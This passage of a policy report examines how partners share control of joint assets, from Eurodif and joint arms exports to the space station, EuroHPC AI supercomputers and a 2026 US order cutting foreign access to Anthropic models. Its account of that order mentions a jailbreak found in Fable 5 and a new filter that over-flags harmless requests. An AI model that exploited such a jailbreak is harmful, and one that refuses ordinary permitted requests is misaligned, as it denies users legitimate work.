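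Iran's experience is weak evidence that a host will cheat an ally in good standing. Iran had repudiated its own contracts, Western sanctions were in force by 1991, and France had reason to fear what Iran would do with the uranium. Eurodif went on supplying its other partners. But the case shows that owning shares gives a partner little protection once the host turns against it. If Westland bought a tenth of the company that runs the Northland data centre, it could end up with a frozen dividend and no computing time.

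### Weapons that need several export licences

A partner in a joint weapons programme can have a veto even if the founding agreement does not grant one, because each government licenses arms exports from its own territory. For example, a German factory needs a German licence to send fuselage sections to Britain for a Saudi order, and the British factory cannot finish the aircraft without those sections.

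In 2018, Germany halted arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen and the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, while France kept selling. This gave Germany an effective veto over exports of Franco-German systems, according to DW's *Germany, France reach arms export deal*. The halt also hindered work on new tanks, combat jets and drones, because both governments thought such projects needed export customers to be viable.

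Germany also blocked a further sale to Saudi Arabia of the Eurofighter, a jet it builds with Britain, Italy and Spain. According to press accounts, it dropped its objection in January 2024, after Saudi forces had shot down Houthi missiles fired at Israel. Germany also held up a sale to Turkey before approving it in 2025. Both refusals lasted until the German government changed its position.

Governments that buy Swiss arms generally promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent. According to press accounts, Switzerland refused German requests in 2022 to send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine for Gepard anti-aircraft guns, citing its neutrality and its laws on exports to countries at war. Germany complied, although it already had the ammunition and Switzerland had no physical means of stopping the transfer.

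A promise was enough here, probably because a breach would have been public and Germany wanted to go on trading with Switzerland. Misuse of a copied AI model would be much less visible. The refusal also had a downside for Switzerland, because the German company Rheinmetall set up a production line in Germany for the same ammunition, which made Germany less dependent on Swiss consent.

These refusals are much easier to trace than red cards. Ministers announce and defend them, partly because voters may approve of keeping weapons out of a war. But nobody seems to have published a full count of refusals across Europe, and the press mostly covers the large ones. Companies may also drop a customer before applying for a licence to avoid a refusal, which would leave no record.

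Governments that lost sales tried to limit the veto. France and Germany agreed on a binding rule in October 2019, and it now forms part of a treaty whose text is in the UK Government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025). Spain is also a party, and Britain joined in December 2025, according to the Dutch Government's record of the *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2023). The treaty therefore covers three of the four countries that build the Eurofighter. It sorts goods as follows:

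| Type of goods | What a partner may refuse |
|---|---|
| Weapons from a joint government programme | Only exports that, in an exceptional situation, compromise its direct interests or national security |
| Weapons from a joint industrial project that all the governments concerned have recognised | The same |
| Other components, up to 20% of the finished system's value | The same, and otherwise it must issue the licence without delay |
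| Other components above 20%, or on a list of sensitive goods | Whatever its own law allows |

Suppose Northland sells a €10 million armoured vehicle containing €1.5 million of Westland's radios. The radios make up 15% of the value, so Westland must normally license them. If they cost €2.5 million, Westland could refuse under its own law, unless the vehicle came from a joint programme or a recognised project. The list of sensitive goods includes ammunition, engines for crewed military aircraft and the homing devices of ground-attack missiles. A state that makes one of these can keep its veto even if the part is cheap.

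A value threshold would be hard to apply to an AI model. The partners could add up the cost of chips and electricity, but they would struggle to price one member's medical records or the work of its best engineers.

For the first two types of goods, a government that objects must tell its partners within two months. The governments then hold high-level talks, and if the weapon comes from a government programme, the objector must make every effort to propose alternatives. Under the defence agreement, a partner that stays silent for two months gives up its ordinary chance to object, whereas in Urenco a partner's silence holds up an export.

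In practice, a determined government can still block a sale. The treaty does not define an exceptional situation or provide for arbitration, so the objecting state effectively decides whether its own objection is valid. A state can also leave the treaty with six months' notice, though it must still follow the rules for requests made before it leaves. Shephard Media's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports* reported that French officials told the news agency AFP in 2019 that the deal removed the problem of either country blocking a sale, but this overstated the deal's effect.

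Finabel's *Towards a Common EU Arms Export Policy* compares the 2019 deal with the Debré-Schmidt accord of 1972, in which France and Germany had already made a general promise not to block each other's exports of jointly made weapons. That accord did not prevent Germany from halting sales to Saudi Arabia, which is another reason to doubt the 2019 deal. The newer deal may make it politically harder to refuse an export, because a partner can now point to a deadline and a narrow exception, but no public dispute has yet tested whether that is enough.

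### Who decides what is peaceful on the space station?

The International Space Station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that acts as one partner. Each partner owns and controls the parts it supplied, but all of them depend on common services such as electricity. The 1998 agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces, gives partners two vetoes over how the station is used. Outsiders can use a laboratory module only with the consensus of all the partners. Under Article 9(3)(b), the partner that provided a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful.

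No partner may use the second power to stop another from drawing on the station's shared resources. If the Northland data centre had the same rule, Westland could keep military work off the centre it had linked to the system, but could not deny Northland's army a share of the common computing power.

This clause came out of a dispute over military research. Spradling's *Military Use of the International Space Station*, a McGill University thesis written after the first version of the agreement in 1988, describes the negotiations. For years the US Defense Department had said it had no use for the station. It reversed its position in December 1986, apparently to keep open the option of research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. The partners had presented the station to their voters as a civilian project.

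Early in 1987 the United States proposed that it be allowed to use its own space station modules for national security without any partner's consent. It also wanted the right to block a partner's use of that partner's own module if the use affected American security or foreign policy. The partners would have had no equivalent right over American modules. They preferred a management body that would decide by consensus whether each use was peaceful, which would have given each of them a veto over American research anywhere on the station.

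The final agreement left each partner to judge the uses of its own modules, so the United States did not get a veto over foreign modules and the partners did not get the say they had hoped for over American ones. In letters attached to the agreement, the partners acknowledged that the United States could use its own modules and the shared infrastructure for national security, provided that the use was peaceful and lawful. NASA, the American space agency, kept the final decision on management questions when the partners could not agree.

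Canada's contribution, a robotic arm, counted as infrastructure, so Canada had no module from which to exclude military work. According to Spradling, it negotiated a right to have NASA buy it out if it wanted to leave over a disagreement that could not be resolved. A state that supplies electricity or land to a shared data centre would be in a similar position, and might find it easier to obtain an agreed price for leaving than a veto. The payment would give the state its money back but would not stop the use it objected to.

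American military experiments have since gone to the partners' modules. According to a NASA presentation (2012), the Defense Department had the first American payload on Europe's Columbus laboratory, in 2008. In April 2025 the U.S. Space Force (2025) launched five military experiments and one from NASA, and a robot installed them on the outside of Columbus. The US Missile Defense Agency, successor to the office that ran Reagan's missile shield programme, took part in the mission. Another set was launched in May 2026, also for installation on Columbus, according to Space Systems Command (2026).

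Europe could have refused to classify these uses as peaceful, but evidently did not. Starlust's *U.S. Space Force reveals the instruments it launched with SpaceX CRS-34* (2026) lists the four military instruments of the 2026 mission, which calibrate antennas, monitor electrical charge on spacecraft, test a part for satellite propulsion and detect gamma-ray bursts. Europe's acceptance could mean that its veto is useless, but these experiments seem innocuous enough that European officials may have had nothing to object to, and American planners may have sent only work they expected Europe to accept.

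The word "peaceful" is also ambiguous. The United States takes it to mean non-aggressive, while others have argued that it means non-military. Petras, in *Military use of the International Space Station*, finds that the partners disagree about the definition and that the agreement does not make clear how far one partner can restrict another. The partners have not needed to agree on a definition because each judges only its own modules. Under the consensus rule they originally sought, they would have needed one, and each military experiment could have reopened the argument.

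The clearest recorded clash was over Russia's agreement to take Dennis Tito, a paying American tourist, to the International Space Station in 2001. The other partners objected during several months of meetings. On 24 April the board that manages the station granted Russia an exemption, according to ESA's *International Space Station partners grant flight exemption for Dennis Tito* (2001). *NASA loses bid to stop joyride flight of Dennis Tito* (Brown, 2001) reported that the board had no options left. Russia controlled the Soyuz capsule, and Tito launched on 28 April. In exchange for the exemption, Russia promised to help write rules for later visitors.

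## Who controls Europe's jointly funded AI computers?

A European state that helps pay for a shared supercomputer gets part of its computing time and chooses who uses that part, but it has almost no power over what its partners run. A similar principle applies on the space station, where each partner judges the uses of its own laboratory and has little say over anyone else's.

Participating states and the EU jointly buy these machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), its members are the EU, represented by the European Commission, and 29 states (the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway). Other countries can join if they take part in certain EU funding programmes. Two industry associations may also be members, but they have no vote. In 2024 the EU added "AI factories",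 which combine a supercomputer suited to training AI models with staff who help companies and researchers use it. There are 19 of them in 16 member states, according to EU Reporter's *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its 'AI Continent' ambition*.

### Owners and voters

EuroHPC owns the AI supercomputers it buys, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024). The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each one. The rest comes mainly from the host state or a hosting consortium of several states. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, and the states divide the remainder among themselves. Five years or more after a machine passes its acceptance test, EuroHPC can transfer it to the centre that runs it, which must pay its remaining value.

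The Commission and each participating state have one representative on EuroHPC's governing board, which tries to reach consensus and votes only if that fails. The EU has half the votes, which it must cast together, and it can veto any decision. How the other half is divided among the states depends on the decision.

| Decision | Who shares the states' half | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership, the administrative budget, who may use the EU's computing time | All states, equally | The EU and at least half the states' votes |
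| Which centres get new machines | EU countries only | The EU and 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their population |
| Buying a particular machine, and later selling it or transferring it | The states that pay for it, by contribution | 75% of all votes |

No single state can block a decision in the first two rows. A decision in the first row passes only if at least 15 of the 29 states vote with the EU. Absent states count towards the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. In the second row, a state would need more than 35% of the population to block a decision alone, but Germany, the largest, has less than a fifth.

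A state can get a veto over decisions in the third row by paying enough. If it pays a fraction *s* of the states' total contribution to a machine, it holds *s*/2 of all the votes and everyone else holds 1 − *s*/2. The others fall short of 75% only if *s* is more than one half. A state can therefore block the purchase or sale of a machine on its own only if it pays more than all the other contributing states combined.

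The regulation uses the word "veto" for a much smaller right, which lets each state refuse to give its own grant money to applicants on its territory. For example, Denmark could keep Danish funds from a Danish company's research project, but this right would not stop the company from applying for the EU's share of time on a supercomputer.

No state can veto changes to EuroHPC's rules, because the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote, can amend them by a qualified majority. All delegations voted for the January 2026 amendment, according to the record in *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), but a state that opposed it could have been outvoted.

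### Seven contributors to one machine

In August 2026 EuroHPC signed a contract with the French company Bull for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer that will be in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland as the hosting consortium. The contract is worth €387.8 million, including maintenance. The budget for the whole LUMI AI Factory, which also includes a support centre and an experimental quantum computer, is over €612 million.

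The table uses the contributions that LUMI AI Factory (2025) published and assumes that votes and computing time are both exactly proportional to them. Poland's €10 million is the amount left over if the states' combined contribution equals the EU's, which it does according to *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), an announcement by Sigma2, which provides Norway's national supercomputers.

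| Contributor | € million | Share of votes and time | Days of the whole machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 306.4 | 50.0% | 183 |
| Finland | 250 | 40.8% | 149 |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3% | 12 |
| Czechia | 11 | 1.8% | 7 |
| Denmark | 10 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Poland | about 10 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Estonia | 5 | 0.8% | 3 |

The real shares may differ slightly. Votes on the supercomputer depend on contributions to the machine itself, which is only part of the budget, and the states may agree to split their computing time another way. But Sigma2 puts Norway's share at just over 3%, which fits the table.

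Finland and the EU together hold about 91% of the votes, so they can pass any decision about buying or selling the machine. Either can also block such a decision. Without Finland, for example, the EU and the five smaller contributors have only 59% of the votes, which is not enough to pass it. The five smaller contributors have 9% between them and cannot block anything, even together.

Their votes matter even less now that EuroHPC has signed a contract with a supplier. The next important vote will probably be on what happens to the machine when EuroHPC gives it up. The machine should start operating in the second half of 2027, so that vote is unlikely before 2032. EuroHPC closes at the end of 2033, and any machines it still owns then will be transferred to their hosts, sold or scrapped.

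The small states gain far more from their computing time than from their votes. On the original LUMI supercomputer, also in Kajaani, expert reviewers allocate EuroHPC's half of the computing time to researchers from across Europe, while each partner state allocates its own share under its own policies, according to Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business*. If LUMI-AI follows the same pattern, Finland and Norway cannot block each other's projects, such as a Norwegian university training a model in Norway's 12 days or a Finnish ministry using Finland's 149 days.

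This arrangement avoids reciprocal vetoes, but it leaves the states few ways to limit one another's use of the computers. The 2024 amendment opens AI supercomputers only to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI that fits EU values. The governing board sets the special access conditions, so a state that objects to a particular use has to persuade a majority to change them. The EU can also claim computing time for emergencies and for its own security and defence.

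### What only the host can do

Finland's power over LUMI-AI goes beyond its votes. CSC, the Finnish national computing centre, will run the machine in its own data centre on electricity from the Finnish grid. EuroHPC's ownership does not give its officials in Luxembourg a way to keep the machine running if CSC turns it off.

Before buying a machine, EuroHPC must sign a hosting agreement with the centre that will host it. The centre has to give users access, keep audited accounts of their computing time, and report by 31 January each year on the previous year's use. EU law governs the agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice rules on disputes. EuroHPC would therefore have a good legal claim against a host that withheld time, but a case could take more than a year, and Norwegian researchers would have no access in the meantime. Norway's own share also depends on what the consortium's members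 have agreed among themselves.

A state that lost access would know at once, because its researchers' computing jobs would stop. It would have much more trouble finding out how its partners use the machine. The yearly accounts record hours and costs, so Denmark might learn that Finland had used 149 days of computing time but not what Finland had run.

The host must also keep the machine secure, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a Finnish ministry could probably exclude a user it considered a threat. Finland's partners would find that decision hard to challenge. Finland could also ration electricity in a crisis or move CSC's engineers to more urgent work. In each case the partners would have to negotiate with Finland, because they have no staff or controls of their own in the building.

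There seems to be no public record of a EuroHPC host cutting off a partner's access. Hosts have a strong incentive to keep sharing their machines, because the EU pays up to half the cost and decides with the other states who gets the next one. Finland hosted LUMI before it won LUMI-AI, and a dispute over withheld computing time would damage its chances of a third. That incentive might not be enough in a war or a serious energy shortage, when Finland could need the machine or the electricity itself.

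Norway's share of LUMI-AI will provide more computing power than all of Olivia, its most powerful national machine, according to Sigma2. If Finland cut off the connection, Norway would lose more than half of its combined capacity on the two machines but could keep its most important work running on Olivia. Replacing the lost capacity would be slow. Marchandon reported in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* that EuroHPC officials already see more demand for AI computing than they can meet, and LUMI-AI itself will take roughly a year from contract to opening.

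### Countries outside the EU

Norway is a full partner in LUMI-AI, but it can't host a EuroHPC supercomputer because the regulation requires every machine to be in an EU country. It also has no vote on which centres get new machines, though it votes on machines it helps buy. If Norway wanted an AI supercomputer on its own soil, it would have to pay for it without EuroHPC's help.

Switzerland is the closest case to exclusion. According to press accounts at the time, the EU stopped treating it as an associate of its main research programme in 2021, after talks on a wider agreement collapsed. Under the 2021 regulation, Switzerland is a EuroHPC member only if it is associated with one of the relevant programmes. However, a former member that helped pay for an earlier machine keeps its vote on that machine.

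Switzerland also stayed in the LUMI consortium. Sigma2's *LUMI Supercomputer*, which cites a May 2023 ranking, gives the number of member countries as ten. When the Netherlands later joined as the eleventh, LUMI still listed Switzerland as a member. Switzerland seems to have lost its say over new projects while keeping its place in one it had already paid for. Iran fared much worse as a shareholder in Eurodif, but its dispute with France was also far more serious.

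New partners can join a consortium if its existing members invite them and the Commission agrees. To join LUMI, the Netherlands needed the approval of its strategic committee. A newcomer cannot reduce the EU's share, so its computing time must come out of the other states' half.

### Gigafactories and a veto in advance

In January 2026 the EU gave EuroHPC the legal power to support AI *gigafactories*, data centres large enough to train and run very large models. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), they are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) had proposed a minimum of 100,000 processors, but the final regulation does not set a number.

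Private companies will pay for most of a gigafactory. The EU covers up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match its contribution. A consortium of companies raises the rest and pays the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU could pay €510 million and the states another €510 million, leaving the consortium to raise €1.98 billion. The EU and the states would each get 17% of the computing time. EuroHPC can own its part of the equipment for at least five years or buy guaranteed computing time in advance.

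Since governments pay only a minority of the cost, the regulation gives them something that EuroHPC's other machines lack, a veto over some of the operator's decisions. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that provide money. The consortium needs its explicit approval before it does any of the following:

- agrees to give access to organisations from outside the EU, where this might raise concerns about EU interests or security;
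- makes major changes to its ownership or finances, or moves critical equipment out of the EU;
- significantly changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

This design has two of the features that are desirable under Aghion and Tirole's model. The consortium must ask before it acts, and a project cannot go ahead if the governments stay silent. But the first item covers only agreements that "might raise concerns", and the regulation does not specify who decides which ones do. A consortium that saw no problem with a foreign customer could sign the contract without asking. Ordinary use by European companies needs no approval.

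It is also unclear whether one state could use this veto alone, because the regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to the hosting agreement. When EuroHPC's governing board votes on matters concerning the body, votes are weighted by contribution and a decision needs 75%, the same threshold as for buying a supercomputer. If Northland paid €400 million of the states' €510 million and Westland paid €110 million, Northland would have about 39% of all votes and Westland 11%, so Northland could block a decision alone but Westland could not.

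Westland would do best to ask for its own veto before EuroHPC invites bids. A state hosting a gigafactory has to promise its money by then, but EuroHPC signs the hosting agreement only after it has chosen a winner. The states and EuroHPC also conclude a joint procurement agreement before the bidding, which sets out the core terms of the competition. Westland would have the most bargaining power while negotiating that agreement, because it could still refuse to pay.

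The amendment also allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models. Developers must make the models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and companies. If that includes the model weights, every member state could run its own copy, whichever country hosted the training.

### Keeping one's own machine

A state can also cooperate without funding another country's computing facility, as in the federated learning project between GENCI and the University of Bristol. Each centre trains a model on its own data and sends the updated weights to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for another round.

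The centre with more data usually counts for more in the average. Suppose a French centre has 300,000 patient records and a British one has 100,000. After a round of training, one of the model's weights is 0.8 in France and 0.4 in Britain. The new shared value is (300,000 × 0.8 + 100,000 × 0.4) / 400,000, or 0.7. The records never leave either country, but the exchanged weights can sometimes reveal part of the data used to train them.

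If the two countries fell out, each would still have its machine, its data and the latest version of the model. Neither could remove what the other had learned from its records, because that is already mixed into the model. Federation protects a country from being cut off better than a share of LUMI-AI does, but gives it no more control over a partner's use. It also costs small states more. Estonia's €5 million buys three days a year on a machine it could not afford alone, but in a federation it would need a useful machine of its own.

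EuroHPC has begun to combine pooling with federation. Under the 2026 amendment, a state that uses certain public funds to build a national machine can ask EuroHPC to connect it to the European network. The machine must be at least as powerful as one of the established EuroHPC supercomputers. EuroHPC does not help pay for it, and the state decides whether to lend any computing time to others. The amendment also allows a gigafactory to have sites in several countries, provided a single consortium runs them as one integrated system. A state that left would still have chips on its soil, but the consortium might own most of them.

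Both methods depend on American chips. Bull is building LUMI-AI, and the French government took the company back into public ownership in March 2026 to protect national technological sovereignty, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. But the processors come from the American company AMD, as they do in the original LUMI. EuroHPC's board can restrict suppliers on security grounds, but it would struggle to find comparable processors if it excluded American chipmakers. The 2026 amendment asks EuroHPC to rely on European suppliers "as far as possible", and it allows joint contracts for advanced processors, which may lower the price gigafactories pay.

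If the United States banned further chip exports, the chips CSC has already installed would keep working. The six states could use LUMI-AI until it wore out or spare parts ran short, but they could not order a successor with the same kind of processor.

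## What happened when Washington cut foreign access to frontier models in 2026?

Finland's shared supercomputer could keep using its chips after an American export ban, but users of a hosted model have nothing to keep using once their access is cut off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Within hours nobody could use either one, and the public waited 19 days to get one of them back.

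### Ninety minutes on a Friday evening

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Anthropic sold it to the public. By then, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some that run power, water and health services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

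The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (10:21 p.m. in London) on Friday 12 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

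Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. On the replacement-time test, foreign users of Fable 5 lost access immediately, but many could switch the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few services can have depended on it.

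The loss of Mythos was more serious. Many allied governments had spent months arranging access for their departments, banks and companies, according to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, and the order made no exception for the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, also lost access. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

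### Competing explanations

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a company both sides trusted had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort.

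Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws. It later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's report contained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could write it. A source at the company told reporters that officials had raised no national security concerns during testing before the launch.

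The public technical evidence supports Anthropic's position, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in software vulnerabilities who read Amazon's paper, thought the techniques mainly helped defenders. The government published no evidence for its position. Officials still had reason to worry about Mythos itself. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the head of the National Security Agency had told him the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

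A ban on foreign users is an odd response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for Americans. But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so the order led to the withdrawal that officials had reportedly requested. The ban better fits another reported concern. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

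Politics may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the Hindustan Times analysis suggests that the administration used export controls as a convenient way to hurt Anthropic, and that the harm to foreigners was incidental. But Anthropic was not the only target. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, though they did not issue an order backed by penalties as they had with Anthropic.

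### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Commerce has often sent such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this order has no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military intelligence in a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but he applied them to Canadians and Britons as well.

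American law restricts exports of technology, and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released any technology to that person. The Harvard essay points out that Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

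Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by *distillation*, which means training a new model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay calls this reply weak. The deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

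Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position more plausible. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick restricted whole models rather than particular answers, and Rozenshtein doubts that remote use alone is an export. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Its members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought existing law clearly covered remote use.

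No court has settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June after its Canadian teams lost access. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored the models, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to its other parts. An ally that wants its own copy of the weights as protection against a cut-off would therefore be asking for the part that Washington has the strongest legal power to withhold.

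### How access came back

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, and who would decide. If members of Congress did not know who could restore access, allied governments probably did not know where to appeal.

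On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. A French engineer at one of the listed companies could therefore use the model again, but the French government could not. Helen Toner of Georgetown University had predicted that the ban could not last, because American AI companies employ so many foreigners. The early return of access for foreign employees suggests that she was right about the companies, though allies had to wait longer. Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

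He lifted the requirement completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the US government, and no other government, early access to powerful new models, prompt information about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

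The restored Fable 5 was more restricted than the original. Its new filter flags more harmless requests, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Some users complained about this within days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article whose publisher discloses a link to Amazon's board. A hospital in Spain that used Fable 5 for programming would have had to accept a change that Anthropic negotiated with Washington alone.

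Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations discussed a plan for "trusted partners" to use advanced American models, mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner on 15 June. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the administration had "an open line of communication" with its allies.

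The talks produced no visible relief before Commerce acted alone. On 26 June, eleven days after the dinner, foreign governments still didn't know when they would regain either model, according to Semafor. In his letter that day, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list of American institutions. Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for every destination, so G7 membership made no difference.

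The talks may have improved the mood. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Trump said after a G7 meeting with company leaders that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. But nobody has shown that allied pressure changed Lutnick's decision, and the government attributes the change to Anthropic's new safeguards.

Little changed after the controls ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that Commerce could still withdraw access when it saw fit. The European Commission was still talking to Anthropic about Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, but this did not get them access to Mythos. An EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope and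 frequency of a future technology dialogue. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners to help set the controls rather than face "something that gets imposed".

### Washington approves the guest list

On 2 June, ten days before the order cutting foreign access, Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The review could last up to 30 days, and the executive order stated that it created no compulsory licensing. But officials soon had a say over who received new models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had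 cleared a broad launch.

Later that month, CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would decide which organisations got early access to new models. Members of Anthropic's Glasswing and partners in OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

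In early August the administration agreed on a voluntary review framework with the leading companies but chose not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what thresholds applied or who was on the list of trusted partners. This secrecy makes it hard for an ally to ask for an exemption, or to tell whether Washington excluded it or the company never proposed it.

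### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

On 16 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to use both models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI had this access under voluntary agreements with the developers. The American government had made no promises, so it could ask the companies to stop providing it without breaking a commitment.

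In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AISI, according to Politico. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted the models withheld until American agencies had tested them and taken steps to secure American systems. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

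The effects on AISI are less clear. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month that AISI did not have Anthropic's new Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An American official told Politico that the review requirement had applied to "every new frontier model". AISI's earlier access would be consistent with that requirement if American agencies had reviewed models first, though Bloomberg called the request a change of policy. British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

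On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision, and the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal, while Narayan said that a recent summit with King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

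The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request in September was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's work on a Google model does not show that it received Mythos 5.1. AISI can also look for dangers in a model before release, but British agencies that want to defend their networks need to use the model every day. Narayan said that two government pilots using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

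### What could the allies claim?

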